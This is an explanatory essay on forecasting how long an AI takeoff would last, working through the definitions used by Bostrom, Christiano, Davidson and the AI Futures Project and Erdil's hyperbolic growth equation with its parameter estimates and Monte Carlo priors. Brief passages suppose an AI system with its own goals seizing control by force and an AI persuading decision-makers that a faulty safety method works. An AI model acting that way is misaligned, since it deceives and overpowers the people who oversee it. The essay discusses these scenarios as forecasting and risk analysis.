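# How long an AI takeoff would last, and how the estimate depends on when AI is deployed

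## What takeoff duration measures, and when the clock starts and stops

An AI takeoff is the period between the arrival of AI that can do most human intellectual work and the far faster growth that may follow in AI's abilities or the world economy. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the vocabulary for discussing takeoffs, sorted the possible durations into bands that run from minutes to centuries.

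How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins. Someone could expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional) in 2028 followed by a ten-year takeoff, or AGI in 2060 followed by a one-month takeoff. Timing and duration may still be linked, and forecasters disagree about the direction. Ege Erdil concluded in *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022) that the later AGI is deployed, the faster the takeoff should be. Tom Davidson found in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, that takeoff tends to be faster if AGI is easy to build, which would also bring it sooner.

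The length of a takeoff matters because it determines how much time people have to notice that something is going wrong and respond. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, a short takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point where it is too late to act. It also leaves fewer months for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do serious harm. And it gives the technology less time to spread, so fewer companies or governments would hold it when it became decisive. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country in front can probably impose its will on everyone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions would have no time in a short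 takeoff for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that AI good enough to make all human AI researchers unnecessary will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

### Why the answer is a distribution

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so estimators have to calculate its duration from other quantities, most of which are also uncertain. Davidson's calculation, for instance, essentially divides the distance AI development still has to cover by the speed at which it is moving. The same calculation for a car journey is simple enough to work through by hand.

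Suppose a host wants to estimate how long a guest's drive will take. The guest lives 10, 20 or 30 kilometres away, and traffic will allow an average speed of 20, 30 or 60 kilometres an hour. The host doesn't know which distance or speed is right, and considers the three distances equally likely and the three speeds equally likely. Probabilities like these, assigned before running the calculation, are called priors. The nine combinations of distance and speed give driving times of 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 60, 60 and 90 minutes.

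The middle value, 30 minutes, is the median, or 50th percentile, with half the probability on either side of it. Similarly, the 90th percentile is the value that only a tenth of the outcomes exceed. Here eight of the nine times are an hour or less, so a host who allows an hour for the drive will allow too little one time in nine. Using only the middle distance and the middle speed gives 40 minutes, which is not the median and leaves out the 90-minute case.

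A takeoff model can have a dozen or more inputs, each with a continuous range, so nobody can list every combination. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer picks a random value for each input from its prior, runs the model, records the duration, and repeats this many times. Sorting the recorded durations gives the percentiles. Davidson's sampling gave a 10th percentile of 0.8 years, a median of 2.9 and a 90th percentile of 12.5, counting only the runs in which full automation arrives by 2100.

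Drawing more samples makes these percentiles more precise but doesn't correct errors in the priors or the model. The model leaves out sudden jumps in AI ability and delays in training and deployment, so Davidson used his judgment to widen the range, moving the 10th percentile down to 0.3 years and the 90th up to 20 years.

### Where to start and stop the clock

An estimate of takeoff duration needs a defined start and end. In Bostrom's classic definition, takeoff starts when a machine reaches roughly human level and ends at strong superintelligence. Barnett's catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Bostrom's description of that endpoint as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal." Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, which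 leaves weeks between the fast and moderate bands. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that the bands correspond to what people could do in the time. Governments could react to a takeoff lasting decades, and engineers could test each more powerful system before building the next, but almost everything in a takeoff lasting hours would depend on preparations that already existed.

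Both of Bostrom's end points are hard to pin down, because it is unclear which abilities must reach human level and how far above that level counts as "vastly" above. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than on intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world product completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a doubling takes about 24 years; a four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year. So a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense includes several years of growth far faster than anything in modern experience before the explosive phase. The test classifies a takeoff as slow or fast but doesn't measure how many years it lasts. It also applies only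 if a one-year doubling eventually happens. Barnett calls the view that growth never gets that extreme "no takeoff".

Davidson treats the test as one case of a more general measure, the ratio between successive doubling times. If doublings took 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and a ratio of 2 or less as slow.

For his main results, though, Davidson measures takeoff by what AI is able to do. The clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to reorganise their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing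 the task. When the clock starts, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world product if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He didn't choose 5% because one isolated success, such as self-driving cars, could start the clock, or 50% because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts its clock when a single company reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather do without its human software engineers than without AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research without people. The last is artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025)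 defines an ASI as being ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Outsiders might not learn that a company had an AC until well after the fact. The end point is even less certain, since the group describes its step from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

Erdil's clock starts at deployment, when people first put AGI to work, including on improving AI. It stops at the finite time when his growth equation reaches infinity, which may be called the model singularity. The equation will have stopped applying by then, presumably after growth has become very fast, so nothing in the world becomes infinite.

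| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Machine at roughly human level | Strong superintelligence | Calendar time, in three bands |
| Christiano | World product completes a four-year doubling | World product first doubles in one year | Yes or no: does the four-year doubling come first? |
| Davidson, main measure | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Years |
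| Davidson, output measure | Economic growth reaches 5% a year | Economic growth reaches 20% a year | Years |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder (AC) | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Years |
| Erdil | AGI deployment | Model singularity | Years |

Some writers use "takeoff speed" to mean a growth rate rather than a duration. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, uses the phrase to mean how fast the economy grows once human-level AI has matured. It describes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting the economy to double every few weeks or months, without an intelligence explosion causing that growth. Whether this counts as a fast takeoff depends on whether the term refers to the final growth rate or the time taken to reach it.

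### What AI can do and what it changes

Bostrom, the AI Futures Project and Davidson (in his main measure) time a capability takeoff, the growth in what AI can do. Christiano's test and Davidson's output measure concern an impact takeoff, the growth in what AI changes in the world. Erdil's definition is somewhere between the two, because his equation measures AI by the economic output it can generate and feeds that output back into improving AI.

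A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson describes ways that either could be faster than the other. Regulation, safety worries and inertia could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and ease only over decades, which would make the impact takeoff slow. Or the delays could shrink as AI improves, since a more capable system may need less help to fit into a business, and the impact takeoff would then be shorter than the capability takeoff. In the extreme case, rules keep AI from having any economic effect until an AI system with its own goals takes control by force.

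Physical limits also separate the capability clock from the economic clock. Building a house still requires pouring concrete, however much cognitive labour is available. In Davidson's growth model, if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion could therefore be an enormous increase in capability that raises output only modestly.

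AI researchers expect a long gap between machines being able to do all human work and machines actually doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports the median dates from a survey of these researchers. They expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 and labour to be fully automated by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded, since the review notes that framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, but the gap is still very large.

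Cotra proposes a third clock, between software and the economy, that tracks progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She measures how many years of progress, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. In her fast scenario, AI improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or less. In her slow scenario, AI cannot speed up its own improvement very much until machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and robots, so the acceleration is visible outside the AI companies before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking.

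### Economic growth as a clock

Davidson thinks the impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has made the main case against using world product to time it.

Kokotajlo argues that the most important date to forecast is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but each requires different abilities and comes with a different delay. To speed up the whole world economy, firms in a great many industries have to design new products, build factories and run AI more cheaply than the workers it replaces. Gaining decisive political influence might take a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run, or even less if the system needs only to persuade the people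 in charge that a faulty safety method works. Kokotajlo thinks the two dates are only loosely connected, so a forecaster who watches growth figures could easily miss the point of no return. He does not claim that the point of no return must come before faster growth.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent, though he later accepted that it supported his case less than he had thought. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world product did not really pick up until about 1850. A critic replied that Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, several times the world's average rate over the two thousand years before the year 1000. Someone watching the leading country instead of the world total would have seen unusual growth.

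The argument for using output is that people can measure it. Statisticians already do, so forecasters who disagree can agree in advance on which figures would prove one of them wrong. AI Impacts, a research group, has even applied an output test to the distant past. It looked for periods in which world product doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By that standard the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. There is no such record of the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and Davidson concedes that his capability measures are mostly not straightforward to observe. The point of no return is even harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists it among six things people may mean when they ask how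 much time is left, and grants that the loss of control would probably be gradual, with no single moment to date.

Christiano also disputes the order of events. He expects AI products to go from design to use much faster than earlier technologies did, so each generation would have time to speed up the economy before a substantially better one replaced it. That is possible, but it is a prediction about how quickly firms will adopt AI, and it could be wrong even if AI itself improves smoothly. Davidson, who uses output measures himself, calls them lagging indicators and warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. So Kokotajlo is right that growth is a poor warning sign, though it is still a good way to judge afterwards whose forecast was correct.

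*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that a takeoff can be fast by the doubling test even if AI improves at a steady pace, because AI could remain a tiny part of the economy for years and then dominate it almost at once. A reply to that post works out when this would happen, assuming that AI output simply adds to human output. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was close to zero and the total was a little under 1, once ordinary human growth is counted. World product therefore doubled over four years before it first doubled in one, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 0.5, as the total goes from 1.5 to 3. The total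 grew by well under 100% in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast. The two cases differ only in AI's growth rate, and AI makes no sudden leap in either.

### Matching the end points

Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years and the median in Erdil's main calculation is three months, but the two estimates cover different periods. Davidson's period ends when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, which is close to where Erdil's begins. Davidson also gives a rough estimate of less than a year for the time from AGI to superintelligence. Erdil's three months is broadly consistent with that, although his period ends at a model singularity rather than at superintelligence.

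People can define "takeoff" differently even when they are discussing the same model. The AI Futures Project gives odds for the time from AC to ASI. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, compares METR's work with that model but uses "takeoff" to mean the time from SAR to ASI and beyond, which leaves out the period between automated coding and automated research. Cotra describes a similar effect with AGI. People who expect AGI within a year or two often have a less demanding definition in mind, so their clock starts earlier and their predicted takeoff looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

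Two takeoff durations are comparable only if they start and end at the same milestones. Adding or subtracting published medians is not a sound way to convert a duration to different milestones, because the medians of two skewed distributions don't necessarily add up to the median of the total. The reliable method is to return to the model, record when each random draw reaches the new milestones, and recalculate the percentiles of the time between them.

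## Choosing a growth equation and estimating its parameters

Erdil's estimate uses an equation that relates the speed of AI progress to the resources working on it. Once the equation's parameters have values, a few lines of uncontroversial algebra give the time from AGI deployment to the model singularity. The values are much less certain than the algebra. The rate parameter r can range from about a quarter to nearly eighty, depending on what counts as AI revenue and AI investment.

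### One equation before AGI and one after

In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, x stands for the yearly output that AI systems can generate and f for what people spend each year on improving AI. Both are fractions of 2022 world product. Before AGI, people do nearly all the work of improving AI, so the growth of x depends on f alone:

dx/dt = r f^(1+B)

The left side is the yearly increase in AI's annual output. On the right, r sets how fast the process runs in calendar time, and B sets how much more than proportionally the rate of improvement rises with spending. If B were 0, doubling spending would double the rate of improvement. With B at 0.5, it multiplies the rate by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

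After AGI, AI can do the work that people did, so its output joins theirs:

dx/dt = r (x+f)^(1+B)

This creates a feedback loop, which Erdil expects to work in two ways. AI can search directly for better designs and training methods, and it can enlarge the economy, which leaves more to spend on AI. The equation combines the two effects. It also assumes that a dollar's worth of AI output improves AI exactly as much as a dollar of human spending, and that r and B stay the same when AI takes over. Erdil needs that last assumption to measure r before AGI exists.

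One reader questioned the claim that human labour is what limits AI progress today, noting that chips also limit it and that labour makes up only 20 to 30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil replied that in a standard model of production, labour's share of costs stays the same however scarce workers become. A country could keep adding machines until replacing worn-out ones used up all its investment. Output would then be stuck for lack of workers, even though wages still made up a quarter of costs. The reader accepted this. Labour can therefore be a bottleneck even when its share of costs is small, though Erdil's argument doesn't establish that it is one in chip making.

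### Solving the equation

If human spending f stays constant, the total x+f obeys the same equation that x would obey alone. It is therefore enough to solve the simpler version, with x standing for all the resources that go into improving AI:

dx/dt = r x^(1+B)

Dividing by x^(1+B) and multiplying by dt puts everything that involves x on one side:

x^(-1-B) dx = r dt

Integrating from time 0, when x has the value x(0), up to time t gives:

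(x(0)^(-B) − x(t)^(-B)) / B = r t

Solving for x(t):

x(t) = (x(0)^(-B) − B r t)^(-1/B)

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. Because the exponent outside it is negative, x grows as the bracket shrinks, and x becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. That moment is the model singularity:

t_s = x(0)^(-B) / (B r)

Doubling r halves the wait. A larger start also shortens it: with B at 0.5, starting with four times the resources halves the time.

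The growth rate, dx/dt divided by x, is r x^B, so it equals r when x is 1. The time to the model singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the starting growth rate. If something is growing at 10% a year and B is 0.5, its model singularity is 20 years away. Each doubling takes 2^(-B) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When B is 0.5, that ratio is 71%, and the first doubling takes up 29% of the total time. If B is 0, all doublings take equally long, so growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

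Erdil uses the formula for a quick check on B. If the world economy was growing at 0.1% a year around 1 CE, the model's singularity should have come 1,000/B years later. If B were 1, it would have come around the year 1000, so B is probably well below 1. If B were 0.5, it would have come around the year 2000, which is also too early, though random setbacks could explain a delay of that size.

### Estimating B from economic history

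People fitted this equation to historical data long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Erdil takes his value of B from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which fits a version of the equation to world product. Roodman's preferred series has 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He calculated the earliest, $1.6 billion, by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For later dates he used published estimates of population and income, and he kept only one observation per decade after 1950 so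 that short-term fluctuations would not distort the long-run pattern.

Roodman's equation adds two terms to Erdil's, one for steady depreciation and one for random shocks such as plagues and wars. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so each run of the equation produces a different possible history. Roodman estimated the parameters by finding the values that made the observed series most probable, calculating the probability of each observation given the previous one. When he tested this method on simulated histories with a known B, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the older least-squares method.

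The preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Three other fits, which add earlier observations or annual data after 1950, give values from 0.43 to 0.63. Large errors in the ancient figures make little difference. Shrinking or inflating them all by their estimated uncertainty, which for the oldest meant dividing or multiplying by about 2.7, moved B only to 0.49 or 0.62. Using output per person instead changes B much more, to 1.7, although the equation fits that series worse and Roodman considers it less suitable there.

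Projected forward from 2019, the preferred fit gives a median date of 2047 for infinite world product. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account, Roodman (2020) takes this as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse. He gives an example of why growth might accelerate. If labour and capital double, output doubles. If technology also doubles, output quadruples, because everyone can use the same idea at once. With four times the output to reinvest, the next round can triple every input, which multiplies output by nine.

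The equation's errors cluster, which means it misses something about the industrial revolution and about the steady growth of recent decades. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, actual world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of his simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, while growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted.

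*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) criticizes the historical data. Garfinkel traces one widely used set of population estimates, covering 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examines archaeological evidence and finds that the best-grounded datasets are, if anything, slight evidence against steadily accelerating growth. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that could have been a one-off change. He also argues that the usual explanation for accelerating growth, that more people produce more ideas, probably overstates innovation's role in premodern growth.

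In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use. He argued that discarding them removes evidence against steady acceleration as well as for it, because growth in that period was slower than steady acceleration would predict. The main rival theory, in which history consists of three eras of exponential growth, needs more parameters and poorly fits the data after 1500, which Garfinkel trusts most. Christiano also doubted that radiocarbon dating can track population growth among people who were changing how they lived and what they left behind.

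Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in bursts. But if each burst is much faster than the last, as Robin Hanson's version of that theory suggests, the next one could still be enormous.

Others who have looked at the dispute don't think it is settled. A very crude check in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) put the industrial revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. That seems fair. The evidence for a B above 0 is decent, but the standard error of 0.05 greatly understates the uncertainty about its value, because it is calculated on the assumption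 that both the equation and the data are correct.

Erdil also needs B to have the same value for AI as for human civilisation. He argues that B has no units, so running history a thousand times faster would change r but not B. That is true, but it only shows that two systems could share a value of B. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a later review of growth theory, offers better support. Through most of history, extra output fed extra people, who produced more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, which would explain why growth stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore the loop, because firms can turn output directly into more of them.

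The same review also suggests a lower value of B. The accelerating growth it describes requires combined returns to scale above 1, and existing estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find put the contribution of research at about 0.32. If doubling every physical input doubles output, total returns are about 1.32 and B is about 0.3 rather than 0.5, a difference that matters a great deal.

### Estimating r from AI revenue in 2021

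To find r, Erdil applies the pre-AGI equation to the AI industry of 2021. He puts AI software revenue at $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment in AI at about $100 billion. With world product at roughly $100 trillion, revenue rose from 5 to 6 ten-thousandths of world product and investment was one thousandth. So dx/dt is 0.0001 and f is 0.001. With B at 0.5:

r = 0.0001 / 0.001^1.5 ≈ 3.2

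Erdil rounds this to 3. For comparison, he converts Roodman's fit to the same units and gets about 0.05 for human civilisation. That figure matches the fit that goes back a million years, while the preferred fit gives about 0.07. Since r is the growth rate at size 1, these values imply the world economy should now be growing at 5 to 7% a year. Actual growth is about half that. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected 3.2% for 2025, and Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* reports a more recent IMF projection of 3.1% for 2026. Estimating civilisation's r from current growth would give about 0.03. AI's r of 3 is between 40 and 100 times as large as these figures, a difference Erdil describes as roughly two orders of magnitude.

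An early critic of the essay thought it overstated what AI models cost. Erdil had assumed that developing a model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, which put the cost of developing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $100 million to $1 billion. The critic thought $20 million was closer, because OpenAI had tested its methods on very small models and then trained the large one once. Erdil replied that $20 million seemed too low once researchers' salaries were included, and that total investment in the field was a better measure anyway.

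The GPT-3 figure does not enter the calculation of r, so the critic's correction does not change the estimate of 3. But r is sensitive to errors in investment. It varies inversely with investment to the power 1.5, so overstating investment by a factor of three makes r about five times too small.

### Eight months from deployment to the model singularity

The simplest case supposes that AGI arrives in 2022 and the whole world economy goes to work on improving it, so that x(0) = 1. With B at 0.5 and r at 3:

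t_s = 1 / (0.5 × 3) = 2/3 of a year, or eight months

Output follows x(t) = (1 − 1.5t)^(-2), with t in years. It first doubles when 1 − 1.5t equals 1/√2, after 0.195 years, or about 70 days. The second doubling takes 50 days and the third 36. Even an overnight switch to AGI with every resource behind it would mean a takeoff of eight months, which Erdil considered moderately strong evidence against a takeoff of about a month if AGI comes soon.

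That argument depends heavily on B, which affects the answer twice. In 2021 each dollar invested in AI bought about ten cents of extra yearly revenue. The calculation then scales investment up a thousandfold, from a thousandth of world product to all of it, and assumes that each dollar becomes 1,000^B times as productive, which is 32 times at B = 0.5 but only 8 times at B = 0.3. Changing B therefore changes r, even with the same 2021 figures.

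| B | Source of the value | r from the 2021 figures | Time to the model singularity if x(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Returns to scale in Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.8 | 4.2 years |
| 0.43 | Roodman's lowest fit | 2.0 | 14 months |
| 0.5 | Erdil's choice | 3.2 | 8 months |
| 0.55 | Roodman's preferred fit | 4.5 | 5 months |
| 0.63 | Roodman's highest fit | 7.8 | 2.5 months |

The eight-month estimate also assumes that the world could spend everything it produces on AI. Erdil calls this assumption fishy. Such a rush would drive up the price of chips, electricity and engineers, so the money would buy much less than it does today. He doubts that the world could effectively devote more than 10 to 20% of its output to AI. The estimate rises to 18 months at 20% and 25 months at 10%. A larger world economy at deployment would bring it back down.

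Another objection draws on Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program. If 5% of a job must be done in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than 20 times faster. Erdil had written that a billion dollars of computing power would greatly speed up any existing AI system, and a reader asked why the law didn't apply. Erdil agreed that it did, but answered that researchers can redesign systems to do more in parallel, as they did when they replaced recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, with transformers. He added that an r only ten to a hundred times that of human civilisation already suggests substantial obstacles.

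This answer works well for AI as it was in 2022, but less well for the end of the curve. A fixed r can reflect the delays that slow AI progress now, but not a delay that only starts to matter when everything else has become fast. If each round of improvement required a two-month training run, the second doubling in the example would already be too fast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues updated their takeoff model to include the time needed to train new models, which lowered its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

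Fixed natural resources may not change the eight-month figure much. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight could supply about a thousand times the energy people now use, and that land could hold nearly a hundred times the present built-up area. So output could grow perhaps a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use either more efficiently. In the example, output reaches a hundred times its starting level in a little over seven months, which is 90% of the time to the model singularity. A ceiling at that level would stop growth there without slowing it earlier. Roodman's simulations include a worse possibility, in which growth uses up natural resources faster than they renew themselves and output collapses.

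The time it takes to build things is a more serious constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15% in its best year. They think shortages of land, energy or machinery are unlikely to keep a fully automated economy from growing 30% a year. Even if they are right, that isn't a good reason to believe the eight-month example, in which growth starts at 300% a year and rises from there.

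### The same calculation with 2025 and 2026 figures

AI companies have grown a lot since Erdil wrote. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. The two companies' revenue can serve as a narrow measure of AI revenue. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives an IMF projection of $123.6 trillion for world product, which implies about $120 trillion for 2025 at the same prices. Using these world product totals instead of the 2022 figure raises r by only about a tenth.

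Under the narrow definition, AI revenue rose by $23.5 billion during 2025, or about 0.02% of world product. In 2026 it has been rising by roughly $115 billion a year, or 0.09%.

A broad definition would cover the whole market for generative AI, which You and Bye put at close to $200 billion a year. If the rest of the market has grown as fast as the two leaders in 2026, the total is rising by about $220 billion a year, or 0.18% of world product. If the rest has not grown at all, the increase is the same as under the narrow definition.

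Investment is harder to estimate. AI companies spend much of their money on serving customers, and they can use the same data centre to train a new model one month and answer users' questions the next. The table below therefore assumes three round sums for investment and keeps B at 0.5 throughout.

| Revenue counted | r if investment is $100 billion a year | r if it is $300 billion | r if it is $1 trillion |
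|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | 41 | 8 | 1.3 |
| All generative AI, 2026, if the rest grew as fast | 77 | 15 | 2.4 |

Starting from x(0) = 1, the model reaches its singularity in almost eight years if r is 0.26 and in nine days if r is 77.

Some of these combinations are unreasonable. The revenue of two companies should be paired with the investment behind those two companies, and the revenue of the whole market with total investment. If those investments were $100 billion and $1 trillion respectively, the narrow r for 2026 would be 41 and the broad r would be 2.4. The broad figure is close to Erdil's original 3. The narrow one would shorten the eight months to 18 days, and his argument against a one-month takeoff would no longer hold.

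Part of this difference comes from the form of the equation. Suppose a wider definition multiplies both revenue growth and investment by ten. The technology is the same, and each dollar still buys the same increase in revenue. But r falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, because under the equation, a larger effort should be more productive per dollar. Any narrow slice of the industry will therefore seem to improve faster than the whole industry. This supports Erdil's preference for total investment, as does the fact that researchers at one company learn from work at the others, but it doesn't specify which investment counts as part of the field.

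Another problem with using the pre-AGI equation in 2026 is that AI already does some of the work of improving AI. If its output counted fully, as it does in the post-AGI equation, the effort behind the narrow estimate would be $205 billion instead of $100 billion, and r would fall from 41 to 14. The right adjustment is presumably smaller, since AI can't yet replace the people who do this work.

### Whether revenue can measure self-improvement

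An advantage of using revenue to measure AI progress is that companies can spend it on chips and researchers, and the equation requires x to be in units that can go back into improving AI. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI better. Revenue also seems to follow ability fairly closely. Lifland and colleagues find that the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale.

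That relationship also shows why r drifts. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If each 15-point step multiplies revenue by ten, each year adds about ten times as many dollars as the year before, even though measured ability is improving at a constant pace. For r to stay constant, investment would have to grow about 4.6-fold a year. If it grows more slowly, r rises and AI appears to be getting better at improving itself, but the reason may be that customers find each step more valuable than the last.

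Revenue can also grow because more people adopt existing models. You and Bye think this growth would almost certainly continue for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. Erdil's calculation would then give a positive r for a technology that had stopped improving. The calculation can also miss improvement, because a much better model that a company keeps for its own researchers adds nothing to revenue, although using it this way may be the most direct form of self-improvement.

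An estimate of r from a single year also depends on whether a breakthrough product arrived around that time. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that the jump in 2026 may have a similar cause, because coding agents became good enough to be widely useful at the end of 2025. The two companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

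Several years of revenue allow a rough test of the equation's shape. The two companies' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of 7.5-fold in 2026. Growth has sped up as revenue has risen, as a hyperbolic equation predicts when revenue feeds back into progress, and the three rates correspond to a B of about 0.2. But three data points are very few, and You and Bye think growth may have slowed within 2026. A new product catching on could also produce this pattern for a few years before revenue levels off.

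A revenue ratio is a reasonable measure of how quickly AI is gaining the money to pay for its own improvement, but a poor measure of how quickly AI could improve itself directly, which would matter most in a takeoff lasting months. In his sampling, Erdil treats r as uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, at one standard deviation. Choosing between a narrow and a broad definition of the AI industry can change r by more than that.

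## Sampling from priors on world product

The formula for the time to the model singularity has four inputs. Two of them, B and r, come from economic history and AI revenue. The other two, P and q, set the starting resources x(0). P is world product in the year of deployment, as a multiple of 2022 world product, and q is the share of that year's world product that people spend on improving AI. Erdil is unsure about all four, so in *Hyperbolic takeoff* he samples each one from a prior.

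| Input | Erdil's prior | Median | Middle half of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| r | Lognormal, log-mean log 3, log-spread log 3 | 3 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| P | Lognormal, log-mean 4.5, log-spread 2.5 | 90 | 17 to 490 |
| q | Lognormal, log-mean −2.7, log-spread log 3 | 6.7% | 3.2% to 14% |

The prior on B is an ordinary bell curve. The other three are lognormal, meaning the natural logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal prior suits a quantity that a forecaster might get wrong by a factor of three rather than by three units, and it never produces a negative number. The log-spread gives the size of the factor. It is log 3 for r and q, so each has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of its median. It is 2.5 for P, a factor of 12, so P has the same chance of being between 7 and 1,100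 times 2022 world product.

### The sampling procedure

1. Draw one random value each for B, r, P and q from their priors.
2. Multiply q by P to get x(0).
3. Compute t_s = x(0)^(-B) / (B r).
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, say 10,000, and keep every t_s.
5. Sort the results from shortest to longest. The 2,500th is the 25th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 7,500th is the 75th percentile.

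Suppose the first draw gives B = 0.6, r = 2, P = 20 and q = 10%. Then x(0) is 2 and t_s is 0.55 years, or about six and a half months. If the second draw gives B = 0.45, r = 6, P = 400 and q = 5%, then x(0) is 20 and t_s is 35 days. None of these eight values is unusual under the priors, yet the first takeoff lasts more than five times as long as the second.

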